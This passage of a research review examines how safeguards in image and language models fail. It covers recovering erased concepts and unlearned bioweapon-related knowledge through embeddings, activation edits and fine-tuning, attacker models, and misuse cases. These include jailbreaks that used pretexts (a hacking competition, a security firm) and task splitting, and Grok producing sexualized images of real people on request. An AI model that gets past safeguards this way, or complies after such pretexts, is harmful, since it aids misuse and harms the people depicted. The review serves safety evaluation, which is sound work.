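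Weng and colleagues also propose a repair called IRECE. Partway through generation, it finds the region of the picture most associated with the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest setting, it reduced ESD's rate from 92.9% to 35.1% and UCE's from 94.9% to about 54%. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the weights unchanged. It estimates whether a prompt contains the concept and, if so, subtracts it from the embedding before generation starts. Both approaches suit a company that hosts its model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the extra step. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares only methods that edit the weights and excludes those that rely on detachable parts.

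### Destroyed or avoided?

The results for embeddings and recovered noise suggest that erased models can still produce a concept even when they no longer do so on request. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an erasure method might work. It may redirect the prompt, so that the model avoids the concept but could still produce it, or it may make images of the concept unlikely under any input, which they call destruction.

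One study tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. Under ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 0% to 4.4% of pictures, depending on the method, so the methods looked about equally good. With embeddings fitted to each erased model, the range was 0.6% to 71.2%. UCE rose from 4.4% to 71.2%, and ESD-x, a version of ESD that changes only cross-attention, rose from 3.6% to 65.9%. STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts during training, reached only 6.3%. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, stayed at 0.6%.

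The methods that resisted the attack also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 75.0% of UCE's pictures but only 52.8% of STEREO's and 52.2% of gradient ascent's. A model that draws other things much worse has less ability left for an attacker to exploit, so its resistance to the attack is not purely a sign of precise removal.

Some methods passed one test and failed another. Lu and colleagues ran the first ten of fifty generation steps on the original model, then had the erased model finish the picture. STEREO's rate rose to 21.2%. RECE, an extension of UCE, reproduced the concept in 45.4% of these pictures, although one prompt attack had succeeded against it only 7.2% of the time. In another test, they added extra noise during generation. This was usually a weaker test than fitting an embedding, but it brought back a church in cases where both of their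 optimised attacks had failed.

They conclude that erasure methods don't divide strictly into avoidance and destruction, since several looked like destruction in one test and avoidance in another. Tests that start from the original model's unfinished picture are also hard to interpret, because that picture already contains some of the concept. The erased model may be completing what the tester supplied, using general skills that nobody tried to remove. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence about what the weights still contain when the tester gives the model more help.

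In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues tried to control for this. With white-box access to the original and the erased model, they identified about 30 internal features whose response to the concept had weakened. They strengthened those features during generation without changing the weights or prompts. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

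Shi and colleagues tested 67 combinations of method and concept, and recovered the concept in 40. They recovered objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations, but artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos in only 14 of 39. With ESD-x, for example, the detector found nudity in 71% of pictures, compared with 6% for the random features. The count of 40 is generous because it includes successes under either of two ways of choosing where to intervene, which separately recovered 22 and 37, and because some test scenes were reused while developing the method. When they fixed the procedure in advance and repeated it on a cat that UCE had erased, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the random control.

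The random control rules out the explanation that any disturbance of the same size would bring the concept back, but the chosen features may still carry the concept in from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that the same intervention could produce the concept even when the prompt did not include it, and they leave open how much information survives erasure. Failure to recover a concept is also weak evidence that it is gone. Their features did not bring back the brushwork of Van Gogh or Monet, but a cruder intervention did, by adding the whole average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

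If someone can get a forbidden picture out of the model with modest effort, it makes little practical difference to the developer whether the weights stored the picture or could easily reassemble it.

### Concepts that return without an attacker

Erased concepts can also come back by accident. People who download an image model often fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own pictures. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) examines what this does to models edited with MACE, a method for removing many concepts at once. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, fine-tuning on only 50 samples for 1,000 steps produced 16% resurgence, as measured by an automatic celebrity detector. Fine-tuning on 250 samples produced 12% after only 20 steps.

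In another experiment from the same paper, MACE erased automobiles from a model. After fine-tuning, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced an automobile, although the user had neither attacked the model nor mentioned automobiles. A threat model that starts from an adversary leaves out this kind of failure. A test that the developer runs only once, before release, also misses it, because even an accurate measurement of the erasure applies only to the weights before fine-tuning.

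Weng and colleagues cite similar work by George and colleagues, who revived erased concepts by fine-tuning with a few samples. They take this as a sign that current erasure methods mainly disrupt the connection between words and pictures. If so, fine-tuning may repair the connection without reteaching the model the concept, which would explain why so few samples are enough.

### Synonyms, sub-concepts and neighbours

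Many words can describe a concept such as nudity, but an erasure method usually starts from one. Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how far the model's noise estimates moved for that word and four related ones. The estimates moved a long way for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". On a set of prompts that had all produced nudity in the original model, the model still produced it 20.4% of the time after erasure. An attack that optimised the prompts raised the rate to 76.1%.

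AEGIS, the method that Li and colleagues propose, replaces the hand-picked word with an embedding computed during training. The embedding is meant to lie near the centre of the group of related words, so that moving the model away from it affects all of them. Three prompt attacks succeeded against AEGIS 12.1%, 8.5% and 3.5% of the time. The rates for SalUn, an earlier method, were fairly close at 19.9%, 11.3% and 7.0%, but its pictures were much poorer. On a common measure of picture quality, where lower is better, the original model scored 16.7, AEGIS 17.4 and SalUn 33.6.

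These are some of the best results so far, but they come from AEGIS's own designers. All three attacks also work through prompts, so the scores provide little evidence about resistance to fitted embeddings or fine-tuning. For a decade, outsiders have kept breaking defences that had passed their authors' tests, so it would be sensible to wait for an independent attack before trusting these results.

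Other recent methods show how difficult it is to resist attacks without damaging other pictures. In a comparison from October 2026, Chatthee and colleagues attacked models from which nudity had been erased. The attack raised ESD's failure rate from 26% to 92% and UCE's from 41% to 92%. STEREO's rose only from 0% to 8%, but its score for damage to other pictures was 139.5, against 4.1 for UCE. Chatthee and colleagues' own method did the least damage in the comparison, at 1.4, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. In a separate trial without an attack, their method removed three concepts from FLUX, a newer image model, with less damage than ESD or UCE.

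Xiong and colleagues say a method has "locality" if erasing one concept changes the chance of any other concept appearing by no more than a small tolerance. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE to measure how far six methods fall short of this. It contains 5,056 prompts covering 79 everyday objects in 11 broad categories, with variations in size, colour and material, such as "a small red wooden car". They generated four pictures per prompt and used automatic classifiers and question-answering models to check what was in them.

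After a broad category was erased, models could still produce most of its members. When a method erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate was above 80% for every method. The methods included AdvUnlearn, which trains on adversarial prompts, so that kind of training did not solve the problem. Models also still produced variants of a single erased object. For example, every method suppressed "a bird", but the models still produced a red bird.

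Erasure also damaged concepts it should have preserved. Accuracy on these fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the greatest loss for those most similar to the target. Once "blue couch" had been erased, for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair. UCE's algebra suggests this pattern of too much change close to the target and too little further away, but Saha and colleagues found it in all six methods.

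Properties of the erased object also turned up elsewhere in the picture. After the method had erased the concept of a bench, the model responded to a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird by drawing a wooden bird. The original model attached such properties to the wrong object in about 36% of pictures. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 62%.

Erasing every variant of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. This requires a list of the variants, which is manageable for couches of three sizes, three colours and three materials. It is harder for sexual content, because people disagree about what the concept includes. Lu and colleagues raise the same problem with art, asking whether erasing Van Gogh from a model should also erase Edvard Munch. Until a developer decides, the same picture can be evidence that the erasure failed or that it correctly preserved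 a separate concept.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Ordinary tests missed most of these failures because they used the same words that the developer had used for the erasure. Attacks showed that other inputs could produce the same pictures, and they revealed differences between methods that had looked equally good. But a method's failure rate can vary between studies and between attacks. Under the same prompt attack on nudity, ESD failed 73% of the time in one of Li and colleagues' comparisons and 92% in Chatthee and colleagues'. In Li and colleagues' tests, STEREO failed 14% of the time under one attack and 46% under another.

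The success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, so it is also a poor measure of how much an attacker has to do. Someone who wants a single nude picture can keep trying, so 8% may be enough. In Chatthee and colleagues' tests, the average attack took between 7 and 15 minutes, depending on the method. That would discourage a casual user, but not someone who intends to share the resulting prompt. Automatic detectors can also count fragments as successes. Shi and colleagues found pictures with cat fur but no cat. Three people judged a sample of 20 pictures from that study's intervention and accepted 10 as showing a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described.

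A success rate also doesn't measure the damage that erasure does to other concepts, and for nudity researchers have no good way to measure it. SEE leaves out people. Chatthee and colleagues checked whether erasing one celebrity harmed pictures of others, but for nudity they reported only general picture quality, because there is no standard set of closely related harmless concepts. A method could therefore score well even if it stops the model from generating swimmers, breastfeeding mothers and medical drawings.

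Finally, many of these experiments assume an attacker who would have no reason to attack the erased model, because anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, which draws all the erased concepts on request. In the black-box tests by Weng and colleagues, the tester already has the original and uses it to prepare inputs for the erased copy. The results are good evidence about how erasure works, but not about what people would do with these particular models.

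In a more realistic case, a developer erases a concept before the first release and never publishes the original model. An attacker could not then finish images that the original had partly generated or copy its internal features. The attacker could still fit an embedding to the erased model using only the published weights and some pictures of the concept. ESD and UCE failed against this attack nine times out of ten.

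## Does removing dangerous knowledge from language models hold up better?

Developers of language models want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Unlearning methods that change an already trained model have held up about as badly as concept erasure in image models. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better, although someone with the weights can still train it back in.

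### From a data point to a topic

Unlearning drew attention at first because of privacy law, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) recount in *The WMDP Benchmark*. If a patient asks a hospital to delete her record, a model trained on that record may still reveal something about her. Let *D* be the training data, *x* the record and *A* the training procedure. Unlearning should turn the trained model, *A*(*D*), into one that nobody could tell apart from

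*A*(*D* without *x*),

a model that never saw the record. Retraining from scratch without *x* meets this standard by construction, so researchers looking for a cheaper method know exactly what it has to match. They can also check whether a membership inference attack still detects *x*.

The standard doesn't work for a topic such as bioweapons, because Rando and colleagues see no way to define a topic by the influence of particular data points. Someone would have to decide which documents teach a model about bioweapons, and documents about other things also contain useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from the few French words in some of its English training documents. Even if researchers agreed on a list of documents, retraining a large model without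 them for comparison would be very expensive, so they judge topic unlearning mostly by test scores.

### A test and a method from 2024

Most of them use a test called WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts who wrote it asked about related knowledge, such as the earlier research that a dangerous project would build on. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

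The scores also partly reflect test-taking skill. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the biology questions.

The same 2024 paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimise the average of

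‖*h*_θ(*x*₁) − *cu*‖² + *α*‖*h*_θ(*x*₀) − *h*₀(*x*₀)‖².

Here *x*₁ is text about the dangerous topic, *x*₀ is ordinary text, and *h*_θ and *h*₀ are the activations of the new and original models at one layer. The vector *u* points in a random direction, and *c* sets its length. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards this meaningless vector, and the second keeps those for ordinary text as they were. *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

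RMU worked as designed on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. It reduced the WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, while the score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues also reported that neither an automated prompt attack nor a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could recover the knowledge.

### Suppressed or absent?

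A model may answer badly because its weights no longer contain the knowledge, or because something stops it from using knowledge it still has. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They count unlearning as a failure if a tester can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training the model on data largely unrelated to the topic. Neither method could teach the model the answers, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

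The researchers had white-box access to three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the published RMU model. They made the second with NPO, which trains a model away from the answers it should forget, and the third with DPO, used here for ordinary refusal training on the same topic. The table gives each model's scores on the WMDP biology questions.

| What the tester did | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
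| Asked the questions normally | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Added text to the prompt, chosen using the weights | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleted a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Altered the activations while the model ran | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples from outside the topic | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Altering the RMU model's activations, without changing its weights, restored its original score. Deleting less than 1% of its weights recovered most of the lost score. Unlearning is supposed to offer stronger protection than refusal training, but the unlearned models did no better overall than the refusal-trained one. The NPO model held up best, but it also lost more general ability, with its MMLU score falling to 52.1%.

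Łucki and colleagues also explain why an automated prompt attack had failed in the original evaluation of RMU. RMU fills the activations with noise when it detects a dangerous topic, which disrupts the standard attack. Some defences for image classifiers had looked strong for a similar reason. The attack worked after modest changes to suit RMU.

These scores come from multiple-choice questions, but an attacker would want more than a correct choice from a list. When Łucki and colleagues used the added text to hold a conversation with the RMU model, its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The experiment is better evidence that the knowledge survived than that an attacker could get useful help from the model.

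In a broader comparison, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and saved versions at different stages of training. Together with one model published by another team, this gave them 65 models. They tested each with five attacks on the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

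To compare the methods before any attack, they used the score

[(*W* − *W*′) − (*U* − *U*′)] / (*W* − 0.25).

*W* and *W*′ are the WMDP biology scores before and after unlearning, and *U* and *U*′ are the averages of three tests of general ability. A method scores 1 if it reduces the model to guessing on the dangerous topic and leaves general ability unchanged. The best method, representation rerouting, cut the WMDP score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.64, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, cut the WMDP score to 0.28 but also cut general ability to about 0.27, so it scored only 0.09.

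Fine-tuning then undid nearly all of this. Che and colleagues allowed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and with representation rerouting, accuracy returned to 66%. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Accuracy stayed at 36% with TAR, but that model had trouble writing fluent text. A model could hardly learn a field of biology from 128 examples, so most of the recovered accuracy probably came from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights.

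Researchers still measure new methods by their scores on WMDP and MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) evaluates a method called UUE this way, and on two larger models compares it only with RMU. Łucki and colleagues' results suggest that such a comparison provides little evidence about what remains in the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learns something, an attacker cannot recover it and has to teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from research on biological threats, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A less strict filter passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering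 added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best methods that change a finished model. They also fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Representation rerouting, which they call circuit-breaking, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. This is the clearest evidence that filtering differs in kind from changing a finished model, since text without the dangerous facts can restore suppressed knowledge but cannot supply knowledge that is absent.

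Filtering did not stop a model from using information that a user supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if anyone can find the documents with a search engine, a model that repeats their contents adds little to the danger.

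Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harmful output. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering can do little about much of what content safety is meant to prevent.

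Two studies from 2026 tested ways to improve on filtering whole documents. Both used much smaller models, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a document that contained a few medical sentences. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth.

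They also measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered one. Token filtering required 13 times as much as RMU, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, using larger models and a different test.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. At about one billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone caught up with the unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, while one trained with both filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

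Even the larger amount is only about 0.01% of the text used for training, and every method in the study failed under the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. These figures don't contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how soon a small model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

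One of their side experiments shows how misleading a score measured before an attack can be. The program that adjusts the weights keeps a running record of earlier adjustments. When ordinary training and suppression shared this record, a small model ended up far worse at medical text than when each had its own. But the model trained with the shared record needed slightly less fine-tuning to catch up, and it had lost much more of its biology knowledge.

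### Is the assumed attacker too strong?

Most of these tests let the attacker do anything to the model, and Rando and colleagues call such threat models "overly strong". Unlearning is meant to keep dangerous knowledge from every adversary, so a tester may fine-tune the model or change its internals as well as query it. They object that this is hard to test, because the search for an attack then covers the weights, which often contain a thousand times as many numbers as an input. It is also unclear what a defence should achieve, since anyone with the weights can edit them. It is difficult to measure the thing that matters, which is whether an edit teaches the model something useful without ruining it.

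Two of the four authors, Rando and Tramèr, also worked with Łucki on the white-box tests of RMU, so they don't object to such tests in principle. The paper on those tests acknowledges that RMU's designers had assumed only black-box access. Li and colleagues had recommended unlearning to companies that host their own models. They imagined such a company applying it again after a customer fine-tuned a model, before the customer could use it.

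The complaint is therefore reasonable for a hosted model. Customers cannot delete weights or alter activations, and many cannot fine-tune. If unlearning fails only against attacks that require such access, it may still be a useful safeguard that the company can combine with filters and account monitoring. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised the score of a model treated with representation rerouting only from 26% to 28%, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 66%. The lower figure is closer to what customers could achieve if the company offers no fine-tuning.

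Che and colleagues nevertheless recommend the strict test for hosted models too. They compare the strict test to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. A company that tests only prompts cannot know whether it has found the worst one. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also ran prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 models.

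The comparison supports using tampering results as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might do, but 66% is not a forecast. The 28% isn't safe to rely on either. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack on RMU reached 34%, while Łucki and colleagues' attack, which was tailored to the method, reached 53.9% on a different model. Finding that attack required access to the weights, but the attack itself was only text. A company that hosts its model would do well to run both kinds of test and assume the true figure lies somewhere between the results.

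The objection that the attacker is unrealistically strong has little force for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can do all of these things. The issue is also becoming more pressing, since *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best hosted ones. A developer who tests only prompts before publishing weights has not tested for attacks that users can carry out. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their release did not include tampering.

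Rando and colleagues' call for carefully limited problems still applies, and a fixed amount of fine-tuning could serve as the limit, as 8/255 did for altered pictures. Researchers could then compete to raise the number of tokens or steps a model withstands. But that number is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands, and their own attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

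They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Their attack used the 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP, and they estimate that assembling a similar collection could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. If so, filtering would protect better against an individual with a rented computer than against a government laboratory with its own experts. Nobody has yet measured how the quality of an attacker's documents affects the result.

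### The biology that everyone else needs

Even with a perfect method, one that permanently removed any chosen facts and left everything else intact, a developer would still have to choose the facts. For example, WMDP covers research on viral vectors, which carry genes into cells. Gene therapy depends on this research, so removing it from a model takes it from medical researchers as well as attackers.

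Li and colleagues ran into this problem with an early version of their method, called CUT. The model kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

Later reports that removal does little damage depend partly on which subjects researchers tested. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of general ability after filtering, but they left virology out of both sets of MMLU questions they used to check, because it overlaps too much with the WMDP questions. They had no obvious alternative, since a good virology score could have meant either that the filter had spared useful knowledge or that it had missed dangerous knowledge. They acknowledge that they did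 not try to settle where the boundary between the two should be, and used WMDP as their target.

In the newer studies too, the subject closest to the target had the largest unintended loss. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression hurt performance on biology questions more than on general ones, though much less than on medical ones. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could easily distinguish medical text from other text, but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it allow one branch of medicine and refuse another.

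A company that hosts its model can avoid part of the problem by giving users different levels of access. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved virologists or security professionals the original. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a filtered model could let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge, which would make the model's ability to use supplied text an advantage. Somebody would have to decide whom to trust, but the company could withdraw access if that decision proved wrong. A developer who publishes the weights can't do this, because everyone downloads the same file.

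## Who is the attacker?

Most of the tests described so far assume an attacker who understands how models work, and many also give the attacker the weights. People who have obtained harmful output often had neither advantage. Some typed a plain request and the model carried it out, while others asked for something harmless and got harmful output they didn't want. A company may also allow the output, although a threat model normally treats the company as the defender.

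The table separates four kinds of actor and gives the main thing a developer or regulator would need to know about each.

| Actor | How the harmful output comes about | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Determined expert | Keeps looking for a way past the safeguards | How much a success costs |
| Casual misuser | Asks plainly and gives up if refused | How often a plain request works |
| Ordinary user | Asks for something harmless | How often harmful output appears anyway |
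| Permissive provider | Allows the output, or builds nothing to stop it | What the company decided, and when |

The same person can belong in different rows at different times. A casual misuser who finds a guide to getting past a filter can do what used to take an expert.

### People who keep trying

Much of the evidence about determined misusers comes from threat reports, in which developers describe accounts they have caught and closed. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google's threat intelligence group studied how state-backed hackers and propagandists used its Gemini models. When these users tried to get around the safeguards, they mostly copied public jailbreaks, changed them slightly, and failed. In November 2025 the same group described a hacker linked to China who had more success. After a refusal, the hacker claimed to be in a hacking competition, and Gemini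 then gave some of the help it had refused.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a larger case that month. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The hackers had skill and money, but they got past the safeguards by telling the model that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time.

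Microsoft reported the case closest to content safety in February 2025. A network it called Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services, altered what the services would do, and sold access to other people, who made sexual images of celebrities. Using stolen credentials is a familiar form of attack in conventional security. The buyers needed no skill, because a few experts had done the difficult part.

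In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that most had added AI to methods they already used. Its February 2026 report describes a user who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. The model refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

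Company reports on misuse cover only people whom the company noticed and chose to write about. They concentrate on spies and criminals and leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model at home, so readers can't tell from them how common each kind of misuse is. The reports do suggest that persistence and a plausible lie matter more in practice than knowledge of gradients.

### One failure rate, two risks

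Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of tries, and that each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a model's safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. The risk from a 1% failure rate therefore depends on how persistent the attacker is. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance of success falls below 10% for a hundred tries but is still about 63% for a thousand.

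When the attackers are a large crowd of casual misusers, the plain failure rate is the right measure. If a million people each make one harmful request, a safeguard that fails 1% of the time lets through about 10,000 harmful outputs, however unskilled the people are.

Real attempts are seldom independent. A determined attacker learns from each refusal and should do better than the formula predicts. An average failure rate of 1% could also mean that the safeguard always fails on one kind of request in a hundred and never on the rest. In that case, a person who wants one particular picture either gets it on the first try or never gets it by repeating the same request. An evaluator can tell whether failures are concentrated in this way or spread across all requests only by repeating each request many times and reporting its results separately.

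Security engineering has a better way to describe strength against a persistent attacker, which is to state how much effort a successful attack takes. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, gives the rating TL-30 to a safe whose door withstands 30 minutes of work with common tools. The safe can still be opened, but the owner can use the rating to work out how soon a guard must arrive after an alarm.

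The same reasoning applies to a generative model. If each try requires *c* in time or money and succeeds with probability *p*, a success requires *c*/*p* on average. With a failure rate of 1% and one minute per try, an attacker needs 100 minutes on average. If the company closes an account after five refused requests, each account has a 4.9% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. If each account costs $20 to set up, the average cost is about $400. Closing accounts makes attacks more expensive, but a success rate measured on the model alone would not show any improvement, because the model is no better at refusing than before.

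Testers have begun to report how much effort attacks take. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across harmful biology requests on the earlier model, and more than seven hours on the later one. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published a leaderboard with a similar aim in July 2026. The 7 to 15 minutes that Chatthee and colleagues needed to attack an erased image model is a similar measure.

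Someone who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak can post it, and the next person can copy it in a minute, whereas a burglar has to drill every safe. The effort needed to find an attack therefore differs from the effort needed to reuse it. The latter depends on how quickly the company notices that the attack is circulating, which a test of the model before release cannot measure.

### Harmful pictures that nobody asked for

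An ordinary user can get a harmful picture by accident, without any effort, so measuring the effort an attack requires doesn't help protect her. The relevant measure for her is how often such accidents happen. Schramowski and colleagues measured something close to this in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), using Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a test set of 4,703 prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion.

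The researchers collected the prompts by searching Lexica, a website that stored users' prompts with the resulting pictures. They used 26 search terms under seven headings, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. The search matched the terms against the pictures, not the wording of the prompts, so many of the prompts it found contain nothing explicit. An automatic toxicity checker flagged only one or two in a hundred, and a filter that looks for forbidden words would have passed most of them.

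The researchers then generated ten pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.4, and two automatic classifiers judged 39% of the pictures inappropriate. A safeguard that steered generation away from a list of unwanted concepts reduced this to 9% at its strongest setting. In a smaller experiment, the researchers typed the name of a country's people followed by "body". About three quarters of the pictures for Japan showed nudity, compared with about a third across all the countries they tried. Nobody had attacked the model; it had learned from pictures and captions collected from the web, where the word "Japanese" evidently often came with sexual pictures of women.

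The 39% overstates how often ordinary requests went wrong, because the researchers looked for prompts whose pictures matched unpleasant search terms. Some of the people who wrote those prompts may also have wanted violent or sexual pictures and chosen their words carefully. I2P showed that early image models could produce such pictures from innocent-looking text, but it doesn't distinguish innocent users from evasive ones, and its figures can't be applied to a current service with filters.

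The National Research Council's warning against probabilistic models doesn't apply to accidents of this kind. A developer can sample real prompts, count the bad pictures and expect next month's users to get about the same proportion, because none of them is trying to make the estimate wrong.

### Grok and the people who simply asked

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit posted images with one click, and many began asking Grok to undress women and children in pictures.

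People who used Grok to make sexualized images of women did not need any special technique. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In their *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

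The *Times* journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The best-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), is higher. The center, a campaign group that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, or 190 a minute. In 101 images, or 0.5% of the sample, the person appeared to be a child, which scales up to about 23,000. Staff reviewed these 101 images by hand.

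The center covered two more days than the *Times* and included men and children, which explains some of the difference. Its sample is large enough to make the 3 million figure fairly precise for what it measured. The figure for children is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The study's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling error. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as images showing sexual poses or fluids. It did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell how many people had consented or whether the originals were already sexualised. If a woman asked Grok for a picture of herself in swimwear on a beach, that picture would count. The 23,000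 figure is an estimate of sexualised images of apparent children, and the center took steps to avoid viewing illegal material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which the study does not support. Some of the images may well meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, but nobody has published a count.

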